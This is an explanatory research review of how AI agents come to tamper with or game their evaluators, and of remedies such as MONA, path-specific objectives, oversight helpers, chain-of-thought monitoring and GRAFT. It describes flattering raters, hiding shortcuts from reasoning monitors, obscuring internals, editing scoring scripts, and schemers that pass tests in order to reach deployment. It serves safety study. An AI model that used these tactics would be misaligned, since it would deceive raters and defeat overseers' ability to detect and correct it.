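The MONA paper orders the ways of producing approval by how much each relies on outcomes. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, as in the main experiments. Handing the prediction to a more powerful forecaster is riskier. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the trick without understanding it. If the overseer plays out the whole task and uses the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

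### What a single step still allows

MONA rates the action the agent executes, so the action can still influence its own rating. Decoupled approval removes that influence too, if its assumption about corruption holds.

| Method | Can an action gain by corrupting its own rating? | Can it gain by corrupting later ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| MONA | Yes | No |
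| Decoupled approval | No, if corruption affects all queries alike | No |

Agents can still learn to tamper with feedback under myopic training. The REALab agents trained with ordinary approval moved the blocks whenever doing so raised the next rating. A MONA agent could likewise mislead the person rating its action by explaining it persuasively.

An agent can also exploit a bad rule within one step. In one coding experiment, some agents wrote a long chain of special cases that returned the expected output for each test. The experimenters penalized long code to discourage this. They argue that such tricks are easier to spot than plans spread over many steps, because a single step offers fewer options and leaves the agent in a situation that people still understand. This is plausible for a short function but less so for a step that rewrites half a repository. Designers therefore have to keep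 each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

Filan also raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo that an overseer who rates the first paragraph of a book has to imagine how the book will turn out. If the overseer imagines a bestseller but fails to notice that it would be propaganda, the approval rewards the first step of a harmful long-term plan, even though the agent optimises only one step.

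Farquhar and colleagues also stress that removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent might have acquired long-term goals in some other way and could use a single step to commit its later selves to them.

### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will normally earn less observed reward than one trained on the whole task, because it does not maximise total reward. Whether this is a real loss depends on how well the observed reward measures performance. In the coding experiment, the MONA agent earned less observed reward but wrote better programs.

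A MONA agent can fail to learn a good strategy that looks bad to its overseer. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move low approval, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it.

MONA can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would earn, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert in every state. If the approval equals the future reward of an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. But both theorems concern observed reward, so if blocking the camera is the best way to earn that reward, an approval signal that predicts it perfectly will favor blocking the camera.

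Designers can recover some performance by letting the agent optimise over several steps before the approval takes over. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon helped the agent complete the task when the approval was noisy, but it also made camera-blocking more likely. Lengthening the horizon can also change performance abruptly. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent earns a total of 91 when it looks one step ahead but −91 when it looks two steps ahead.

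The MONA paper advises against using the method on the systems of early 2025, arguing that developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. It recommends MONA when developers cannot tolerate even a few disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all.

### Learned approval in 2026

Outside a toy grid, nobody can calculate the approval from a known good policy, so a model has to learn it. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried learning the approval in the grid world. Heath reran the simple tabular version of the original experiment and confirmed the neural-network percentages from the original team's released data, without training the networks again.

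Heath then used two small classifiers to replace the exact approval with the difference between two predicted probabilities, that an action belonged to intended behaviour and that it belonged to camera-blocking. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

This result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to cheat. Most configurations also had only one run. Heath acknowledges these limits and leaves open whether longer training would restore the agent's ability, its cheating or both. The design also loses part of MONA's advantage, because MONA is meant to prevent tricks that the overseer has not recognised, while a classifier that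 predicts camera-blocking needs examples of it.

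## Protecting raters who can be swayed

Decoupled approval assumes that an action the agent has not executed cannot affect anyone. But a written answer takes effect as soon as the rater reads it, and the rater has to read it to judge it, so no design can remove the path from answer to judgement. Designers can change the reward the agent gets through that path, or help the rater.

### Penalising influence or ignoring it

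In the earlier approval table, the rater approves the plain answer with probability 0.70 and the flattering one, which improves the rater's mood, with probability 0.85. One remedy is an impact penalty, which subtracts λ from the reward if the rater's mood differs from what it would have been after a baseline action. With the plain answer as the baseline, the flattering answer has an expected reward of 0.85 − λ, so the agent prefers the plain answer only if λ exceeds 0.15.

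*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a different remedy, a path-specific objective, which counts only the reward that reaches the agent along chosen causal paths. Here it scores both answers as if the mood had stayed neutral, regardless of how they affect the real rater.

| Objective | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.70 | 0.85 |
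| Approval with a penalty of 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Approval with a penalty of 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Path-specific, mood held neutral | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The right penalty depends on the rater. If flattery raised a second rater's approval by 0.30, a penalty of 0.20 would stop the assistant from flattering the first rater but not the second. The path-specific objective does not require tuning a penalty.

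The two methods also treat harmless influence differently. Suppose a thorough answer has a 0.80 probability of approval and also gives the reader a new interest, while a narrow answer has a 0.70 probability of approval and changes nothing. A penalty of 0.20 for changed interests lowers the thorough answer's score to 0.60, so the assistant gives the narrow one. The path-specific objective leaves the thorough answer's score at 0.80 if the approval does not depend on the new interest.

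Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain this with the graphical test in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. When the agent is penalized for moving a person's preferences away from a baseline, a directed path still runs from its decision through those preferences to the reward, so it may have an incentive to control them. It now gains by keeping them at the baseline, for example by steering a user away from new interests. An assistant penalized for changing a user's mood might follow a pleasing answer with a curt remark to cancel the effect.

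### The formal construction

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt divide the state of the world into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. A variable is delicate if designers find it hard to say which of its values are good and deliberate influence on it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical to rank them. In the flattery example, Z is the rater's mood.

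The objective compares a candidate action a with a default action ā. For one setting ε of all the random noise, the calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the policy π that the agent expects to follow later, so that only the present decision remains open.
2. Work out the values Z would take if the agent chose ā. Call them Z_ā.
3. Work out everything else as if the agent chose a, but use Z_ā wherever Z affects another variable.
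4. Add up the resulting rewards.

The result is the nested counterfactual

U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε),

and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value. The test for an instrumental control incentive uses a quantity of the same kind, which the path-specific objective turns into the agent's score.

The construction deletes every arrow into the delicate state Z from the agent's present and later actions and from the robust state S. It deletes the arrows from S because an action could otherwise influence Z through S. The edited diagram has no directed path from the decision to Z, so it admits no instrumental control incentive on Z. The original arrows still describe the world, but the agent optimizes its objective in the edited diagram, so an analyst should test the edited one.

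The choice of default matters. If a deployed assistant already flatters and the designers take its present behaviour as the default, the objective scores answers with the rater's mood fixed at warm. Flattery then scores 0.85 and the plain answer 0.80, so the assistant keeps flattering.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe three ways to set the delicate state. Designers can simulate how it would develop under a trusted policy, apply a rule for how it usually develops, or keep it at its current value. The value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. Several earlier designs fit this scheme. The counterfactual reward function uses a trusted policy. Current-reward-function optimisation treats the reward function as the delicate state and keeps it at its current value. Decoupled approval draws its default action from the agent's own policy.

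### What the designers have to know

To use this objective, designers need a causal graph, a decision about which variables are delicate, and a way to observe those variables. A rater's mood and beliefs are hard to measure. The designers also need the probability that a rater in a neutral mood would approve a flattering answer. Ordinary ratings don't include this case, because flattery always warms the rater's mood in this example. The designers would have to keep a rater's mood neutral while showing the flattering answer, or build a model that predicts the result.

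When an interaction lasts several steps, even unlimited experiments may not be enough to calculate the path-specific objective. Suppose the first answer affects what the user asks next, and that question affects both the user's later mood and the later reward. Designers must then calculate the reward using the question that followed the actual answer, but calculate the mood using the question that would have followed the default answer, and no single conversation contains both. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers can calculate the effect in a simulator, where they can rerun the same events with a different action, or estimate it under further assumptions. An inaccurate estimate still removes the incentive to influence the user's mood as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action, though the agent may then choose worse answers.

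An impact penalty needs a causal model too, because it compares the actual person with a hypothetical one. Ward, Everitt and colleagues cite work that inferred such a model from a user's interactions with a recommender system, but only in a toy environment.

### Influence without an incentive

A small test problem shows how a path-specific agent treats a delicate state that has already changed. An agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can shove the person into the river. A standard agent does so and earns 10. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person will stay in place whatever it does, so it takes the long path. When the experimenters made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes shoved the person by accident and then took the short path.

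Farquhar, Carey and Everitt regard this adaptability as desirable in many cases, but it is less desirable with a rater. If a plain answer happens to cheer the rater up, an assistant that treats the rater's mood as fixed at its current value will flatter on the next turn, because flattery scores higher when the rater is in a good mood.

Their other experiment simulated a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in the topics they see. The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty to the platform as robust. All three ways of setting the delicate state had no appreciable effect on loyalty and caused no meaningful loss of accuracy. They slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics repeatedly.

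A path-specific recommender will still show articles that radicalise a user if those articles also interest the user most, so an echo chamber can form even though the recommender has no incentive to create one. The method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt define as unlikely to be harmed by side effects. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences from many directions. Stability is much harder to prove than instability, which a single example can establish. Ward, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the objective with other techniques, but warn that adding an impact penalty would bring back some of the bad incentives.

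### Preferences that change under influence

Both remedies need a reference point for the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines how to choose one. It models a person as having a cognitive state θₜ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions and can change with the system's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can be good under one state's reward function and bad under another's.

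In their main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self rates this at −100 per step and his influenced self rates it at +100. If the system stops, Bob returns to his original state. The best policy depends on which Bob does the scoring:

- If Bob scores each step as he feels at the time, the first step costs 100 and each later one gains 100. Influencing him pays off from the third step.
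- If Bob scores everything at the end, influence pays off even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this with ordinary training on human feedback, in which raters judge an answer after reading it.
- If Bob's initial state scores everything, the system leaves him alone when he starts out as his original self. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, even if he later changes his mind by chance.

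Another option is to use the preferences Bob would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues place the path-specific objective in this group. This approach allows for natural changes in a person, but does not reward the system for helping someone develop beyond those changes.

It can also lead to influence that the person comes to regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he keeps the ambition but does not pursue it. A system that scores future outcomes by this ambition urges him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it, and his new self rates each step at −10. The system's objective ignored this change in his preferences, though the system was not trying to cause it.

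A shorter horizon, which MONA uses to limit tampering with later feedback, does not reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait earns more reward for a recommender that looks only one step ahead. A longer horizon would account for the clicks lost later, when disappointed users trust the recommendations less. But other kinds of influence take several steps to increase reward, so a longer horizon strengthens the incentive to use them.

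Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. In Bob's case, the system may then do nothing. Inaction is also hard to define for a rater whose job is to read answers, since a silent assistant gives the rater nothing to judge.

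The formal model does not distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate influence. The same numbers could describe Bob as a reluctant pupil who comes to love mathematics, and many people would then want the system to influence him. Designers have to decide which influence is legitimate before they can choose a default for a path-specific objective or a baseline for a penalty.

### Adding a second evaluator

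Designers can also help the rater resist influence. In scalable oversight, a helper model reads the agent's answer and advises the rater, for instance by pointing out an error in a convincing summary. Let D be the answer, H the helper's advice, E the rater's verdict and U the reward. The diagram has the paths

D → E → U and D → H → E → U.

The first path, which worried the designers, is still there. The second passes through the helper's advice, so the diagram also admits an instrumental control incentive on H. An agent may gain by writing an answer that misleads the helper. It may also become an evaluation simulator of the rater and helper together.

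The same analysis applies when the rater uses a tool to infer the agent's plans from the network's internal activations. Ward, Everitt and colleagues argue that the internals should then count as the agent's decision. If the rater rewarded different behaviour, training would produce different internals, but the way the internals generate behaviour would stay the same. The internals affect the tool's reading, which affects the rater's verdict and therefore the reward, so the agent may have an incentive to obscure its internals.

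None of this means that help is useless, because a helper can make deception unprofitable without removing the path. Suppose a helper catches flattery with probability q, and its warning returns the rater to a neutral mood. Flattery then earns

0.85 − 0.25q,

which is less than the plain answer's 0.70 if q is above 0.6. A helper that misses a third of all flattery would still make the plain answer optimal. But if the agent finds a subtler compliment that the helper catches only 20% of the time, this earns 0.80 and beats the plain answer again. The helper therefore has to be reliable on the flattery the agent could learn, which may differ from the flattery in the helper's test set.

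There is evidence that extra information helps. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, tested a language model that monitors another model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Monitoring this reasoning could detect reward hacking in coding tasks far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model. Adding such a monitor to the training reward also improved the agent under light optimisation.

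Heavier training can make the monitor a target. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, cite models that learned to cheat too subtly for a judge to notice, to trick a judge by impersonating it, or to get around it by acting on its surroundings. Ward, Everitt and colleagues warn that a helper and the agent might also manipulate the rater together if their goals made this worthwhile, even if each cared only about the current step. Oversight schemes usually rely on the helper to criticise the agent as sharply as it can, a disposition that training must also produce.

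### When Google penalised written reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning gives the designers a choice. If they only record its verdict, the verdict has no arrow to the reward, and the agent gains nothing in training by fooling the monitor. If they subtract reward for suspicious reasoning, they create the path

reasoning → monitor → reward.

The agent can raise its reward along this path by changing what it writes without changing what it does. Suppose a shortcut earns 1, an honest attempt at a hard problem earns 0.4 on average, and the monitor subtracts 2 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Taking the shortcut then earns −1 if the reasoning mentions it and 1 if it doesn't, so the agent's optimal policy is to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

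Google found this pattern in one of its own training runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. They give this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

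*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with it became 26% more common. A developer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

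This was a small run that produced no released model, and Google analysed it afterwards rather than designing it as an experiment. The monitor also still had some value, since the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But if the total number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

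### Routing the cheating into removable parameters

Ward, Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, a way to use a monitor in training without adding its verdict to the reward. GRAFT adapts gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced to choose which parts of a network learn from which data.

GRAFT leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and adds two sets of new neurons to each layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Training then works as follows:

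1. The model attempts tasks with both adapters switched on, and each attempt receives its ordinary reward.
2. A monitor flags some attempts as cheating.
3. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, at double strength. Unflagged attempts update both adapters.
4. In separate "anchor" tasks, usually ones that do not allow cheating, the model trains with only the retain adapter switched on.
5. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

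A simple test shows how GRAFT differs from a penalty. A model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor recognises every one of these words except "indeed". A model trained with penalties learns to write "indeed" consistently, because it is the only one that still earns the bonus. Under GRAFT, "actually" and "indeed" earn the same reward, so training does not favour the word the monitor misses.

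The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to return both a solution and the test that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every fake test but neither of the other two kinds of cheating.

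| Training method | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26%, all by means the monitor misses |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | Nearly zero |

The penalty removed the fake tests, but the model learned to delete the rule about reusing numbers instead. Changing the penalty's size made little difference. A developer with only this monitor would have seen a perfect record. Before the deletion, the GRAFT model used fake tests on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the original model in a version that did not allow cheating.

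GRAFT tries to keep evaluator-fooling behaviour in a part of the network that the developers can remove, so that the deployed model is no longer the one that training optimised. The incentive in the causal influence diagram does not change, because the observed reward is the same and during training the whole model still gains by fooling the evaluator. Developers cannot predict from a causal influence diagram of the task whether the behaviour will stay in the removable part.

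Undetected cheating does update the retain adapter, so Ward and colleagues suggest three explanations for the result. First, a model that already earns full reward through detectable cheating gains little from exploring other ways to cheat. Second, the forget adapter may make undetected cheating likely enough that each instance teaches the retain adapter little. Third, the forget adapter may absorb most of what the model learns from undetected cheating. The first explanation fits the puzzle experiment, where new kinds of cheating did not emerge, but not some of the smaller tests, where the model used undetectable tricks throughout training. The evidence for the other two is limited.

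The method can fail if what the forget adapter learns from detected cheating does not carry over to undetected cheating. Useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be deleted with it, and GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. If the model comes to cheat on every attempt, it produces no honest work to learn from. False alarms are also a risk, because an honest attempt that the monitor flags trains only the forget adapter. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a blog post on a related method, notes that two earlier gradient-routing papers varied how many bad examples were left unlabeled but did not test false alarms.

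The reinforcement learning experiments used simple programmed monitors and single-turn tasks, which the researchers chose because penalties fail on them. The researchers did not test a language model as the monitor or a person as the rater. To use GRAFT against flattery, developers would need a monitor that recognises some flattering answers, and they would have to hope that subtler flattery depends on the same removable parameters. Ward, Hu and colleagues suggest that developers with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing. Penalties make more sense for a monitor that misses few kinds of cheating, because the model then has few undetected kinds to learn.

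## Whether training produces an agent that acts on the incentive

An incentive shows what an optimal policy would gain, but training may not produce an optimal policy. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, argue that incentives still capture key forces on an agent's behaviour, even when nobody fully understands its internal workings. An incentive to tamper predicts what a trained network does only if the network has learned tampering as a habit, or knows that tampering would earn reward and cares about that reward.

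An agent forms a habit of tampering when it happens to tamper during training and earns reward for it, as the standard REALab agent did when it carried the blocks around. The habit extends only to opportunities that resemble the ones in training. An agent that cares about reward can also work out that tampering would increase its reward in a situation it has never encountered. Researchers call this reward-seeking, a trained model's tendency to act on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, and they disagree about whether training produces it.

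### The argument that reward does not become the goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained with reinforcement learning will probably not make reward their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. His essay concerns model-free policy-gradient algorithms.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish in the centre of the view, grab it". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot already has them and they helped produce the action. If the robot later learns that the button controls its training, it will already care about rubbish, and it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press more and tidy less.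 It therefore leaves the button alone, for much the same reason that a TI-considering agent preserves its reward function.

This doesn't rule out tampering. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that such an agent would probably want control of the button, if only to stop others from changing its values. If so, an agent with no interest in reward could still lock its evaluator.

Turner also rejects two common arguments that training will produce agents that optimise for reward. The proofs that reinforcement learning finds an optimal policy require the agent to try every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Training selects policies that earn high reward, but it selects equally for pursuing anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, training favours a policy that aims for the red object as strongly as one that aims for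 reward. Similarly, few people aim to pass on their genes, even though evolution selected them for doing so.

Paul Christiano objected in the comments that, if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. Lukas Finnveden added that the maze argument requires reward and task to coincide almost perfectly. When people grade the agent, it can nearly always earn slightly more by working out what they will like. Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, that the agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. An agent that comes to value the task early may avoid the experiences that would change its mind, and other features of the algorithm, such as regularisation, may outweigh a small difference in reward.

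Language models also weaken the argument. Training could not strengthen the robot's thoughts about reward because it had none, but a language model has learned about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed this case, and he has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought. He had also acknowledged that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because the tasks all have reward in common.

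### The argument that an advanced agent would intervene

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach the opposite conclusion about an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. In their example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display and passes the number to the agent as its reward.

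Two models fit every reward the agent has received. The reward is the number on the box in the "distal" model and the number the camera records in the "proximal" model. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent discards the distal model. Its best plan is then to control what the camera records and to stop anyone from interfering.

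The designers could add a button that marks such rewards as wrong. The agent could then hypothesize that reward is the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button, which fits the data just as well.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out the argument's six assumptions and describes agents for which some of them fail.

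| Assumption about the agent | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that need no such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and values information | A pessimistic agent that avoids plans with unfamiliar results |
| It does not consider the proximal model far less plausible than the distal one | A chess program, for which "win the game" is much simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
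| It can test the two models cheaply | A myopic agent, for which a test uses up much of the time it cares about |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, which cares only about rewards before the door opens |
| It can beat less capable opponents who try to stop it | Overseers of similar ability, though Cohen expects them to cooperate with it |

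Turner mainly objects to a premise behind the first two assumptions, that the agent looks for the source of its reward because it wants more reward. A robot that cares about rubbish rather than reward has no reason to run the experiment with the paper.

Cohen replies that an agent facing one new video game after another has to discover during play what counts as success. It must therefore treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. In his terms, an agent that "just wants to win at chess" has an enormous bias towards the distal model. He considers the comparison with evolution weak because evolution is slow and works only through real lives. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model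 of the world could simulate such a novelty in advance.

The reply about video games shows that a flexible agent needs evidence about its goal, but not that it must value the evidence for its own sake. An assistant can take "perfect, that's great" as a sign that it has helped without wanting to hear the words. The third assumption raises the question of whether it comes to want the words or the help, and neither side has a measurement that answers it. Turner's account gives a reason to expect a bias towards the task in agents that learn about the world before they learn about their reward channel, but that reason is weaker for language models.

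### What the agent believes about its evaluator

The causal diagram represents the real environment, but the agent acts on its own model of that environment. A coding agent that doesn't know the reviewer reads the test log has no reason of its own to edit the log, even if a path from the log to the reward exists.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses separate causal models for the world, M, and the agent, M̂. It calls an agent grounded if both models give the same probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment. M̂ only has to reproduce the agent's choices, so it need not match how the network works inside.

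Richens and Everitt's theorem gives one reason to expect M̂ to resemble M, because a robustly capable agent must have learned the causes of its utility. But the original proof excludes tasks in which the decision affects the utility through the environment. *Proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, an informal walk-through, calls this restriction "pretty major". The restriction rules out every tampering diagram, since tampering works through the evaluator. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on extending the theorem to such tasks.

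Even the extended theorem would not settle the dispute about reward. Under the theorem, an agent that adapts optimally for a given utility knows how that utility arises. If the utility is the observed reward, the theorem assumes the adaptability that Turner doubts.

### From incentive to intention

Unlike an incentive, which depends on the objective, an intention depends on why the agent acts as it does. In 2024, Ward and co-authors proposed a formal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends to influence X if some other policy would have served it at least as well had X been guaranteed to turn out as it does under the agent's actual policy.

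In the earlier flattery example, suppose that a rater in a warm mood approves plain answers with probability 0.90 and flattering ones with probability 0.85. A plain answer leaves the mood neutral and earns 0.70, so the assistant flatters. It would give the plain answer if the rater arrived in a warm mood, so it flatters in order to warm the mood. In the original example, a plain answer in a warm mood earned only 0.80, so the assistant would flatter even a rater who was already in a warm mood. In that case, the change of mood alone does not pass the test for intention, although the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the mood.

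An analyst can apply the definition of intention to the agent's own model or to the real environment. Ward and co-authors show that both give the same result if the agent is robustly optimal. The results can differ for a less capable agent, so an analyst who sees only the environment may attribute the wrong intention to it.

### The network or its output?

These tests also require the analyst to say which variable is the agent's decision. *Discovering Agents* addresses this by giving each variable a mechanism node that represents how the variable depends on its parents. An arrow runs from one mechanism to another if, with all other mechanisms held fixed, changing the first and retraining the system would change the second.

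When a diagram shows both a network's internals and its behaviour, Ward and colleagues count the internals as the decision, because an arrow runs from the rater's feedback policy to the mechanism for the internals but not to the mechanism for behaviour. If the diagram leaves out the internals, the mechanism for behaviour does respond to feedback, so behaviour can be the decision.

This method detects adaptation through retraining, which is consistent with both sides of the dispute. Suppose developers replace a lenient code reviewer with a strict one. If they retrain the agent, Turner and Cohen would both expect its behaviour to change. If they only tell the trained agent about the new reviewer, a reward-seeker changes its behaviour at once, while an agent with fixed habits carries on as before. To learn whether the trained network responds to its evaluator, an analyst has to use the second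 test, which holds the weights fixed.

### Which motives training selects

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, draw a causal graph of the selection process itself. Where an ordinary influence diagram asks which actions raise the reward, theirs asks which motives lead to actions that preserve those motives. For a coding agent, the main path is

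motive → actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power.

Three kinds of motive can produce the most strongly selected behaviour in this graph:

- A fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment, or something just upstream of it. Reward-seekers belong here.
- A schemer wants something downstream, such as long-term power, and seeks reward in training so that it will reach deployment with its goals intact.
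- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together earn full reward.

Flawed grading puts the motives the developers intended at a disadvantage. For example, an agent that wants only to pass correct tests loses reward when a test is wrong.

Tampering does not always strengthen the motive behind it. A model whose motive is a high reward figure in the log files may edit the files. Training does not use the edited figure, so the edit does not reinforce the motive. If the model cannot edit the files and has to pass tests to raise the figure, training reinforces the motive along with the work that passes the tests.

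Selection acts on whatever motives the network starts with, so Mallen and Shlegeris compare it to updating a prior. In an invented example, a network starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of doing the task over seeking reward, and each round of training multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 1.05. Reward-seeking has only about a 10% share after 50 rounds and overtakes the other motive after 95. If reward-seeking's advantage were a tenth as large, overtaking would take more than 900 rounds, and if both motives always earned the same reward, the odds would never change. Finnveden's objection to Turner is, in effect, that the advantage is rarely zero. Turner's position is more plausible when the advantage is small and training is short.

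The prior is harder to estimate. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. But narrow habits need less computation at each step, which favours kludges. Pretraining on human text may favour the intended motives. Some people think the prior favours scheming because many different long-term goals would lead to it, but one commenter objected that counting goals means little without an account of what neural networks tend to learn.

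Developers also test models and discard some before deployment. This works against plain reward-seekers, which can reveal their motives, but less against schemers, which have a reason to pass the tests. MONA's approach of giving feedback on each step instead of on outcomes also doesn't make schemers less favoured in this model.

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the graph would predict little if early accidents decide which motives develop, for instance if a few penalties stop an agent from ever exploring a trick again. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that reflection, and ideas that AI systems pass to one another, might shape motives more than training does.

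### How much behaviour can reveal

Watching the agent for longer may not reveal its motive, because two goals can produce the same behaviour in training, as Friedl and colleagues showed for honest agents and evaluation simulators. Bellot and colleagues show that prediction can fail even when observers know what the agent maximises, because they don't know its causal model.

In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments to maximise an outcome Y, which also depends on blood pressure. The system has an exact model of each treatment's effects in the training population. The developers then deploy it on patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one value. Two causal models fit all the training data but make different predictions for these patients.

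| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average Y in training, under both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average Y with blood pressure fixed, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average Y with blood pressure fixed, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The system will choose treatment 1 if it has learned the first model and treatment 0 if it has learned the second. Its past behaviour does not show which model it has learned.

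Bellot and colleagues also prove when observers can rule a decision out. Suppose Y lies between 0 and 1, an intervention fixes a variable at z, and the agent observes nothing else before deciding. Observers can then rule out a decision d* if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] > P_d*(z) E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z).

The left side assumes that d earns 0 whenever the variable did not already have the value z, and the right side assumes that d* earns 1 in those cases. If the left side is still larger, the agent must prefer d under any causal model that fits the data.

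As an invented example, let z mean that a coding agent can write to its scoring script. In training episodes where it could, honest work earned 0.8 on average, and editing the script earned 0.1 because a monitor usually caught it. If the script was writable in 90% of training episodes, honest work is worth at least 0.72 to the agent and editing at most 0.19, so observers can rule out editing. If it was writable in only 10%, honest work is worth at least 0.08 and editing at most 0.91, so observers cannot rule out editing. Training an agent mostly without write access therefore gives little evidence about what it will do when it has access. The guarantee also assumes that the agent is grounded and maximises the Y that observers measured. Observers can rule out even less if they also doubt the agent's motive.

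### Observations that would favour each side

Ordinary reward hacking is weak evidence about an agent's motives, because a reward-seeker, a schemer and an agent with bad habits may all hard-code the answers to a test. Their behavior differs more when developers separate the reward from the things that usually accompany it.

| Situation | Reward-seeker | Agent with learned habits | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
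| The agent learns of a new grading rule, without retraining | Follows the new rule | Mostly carries on as before | Follows it if that helps it reach deployment |
| Developers credibly offer high reward for harmful behaviour | Takes the offer | Accepts only if it resembles something rewarded in training | Declines, to avoid exposure |
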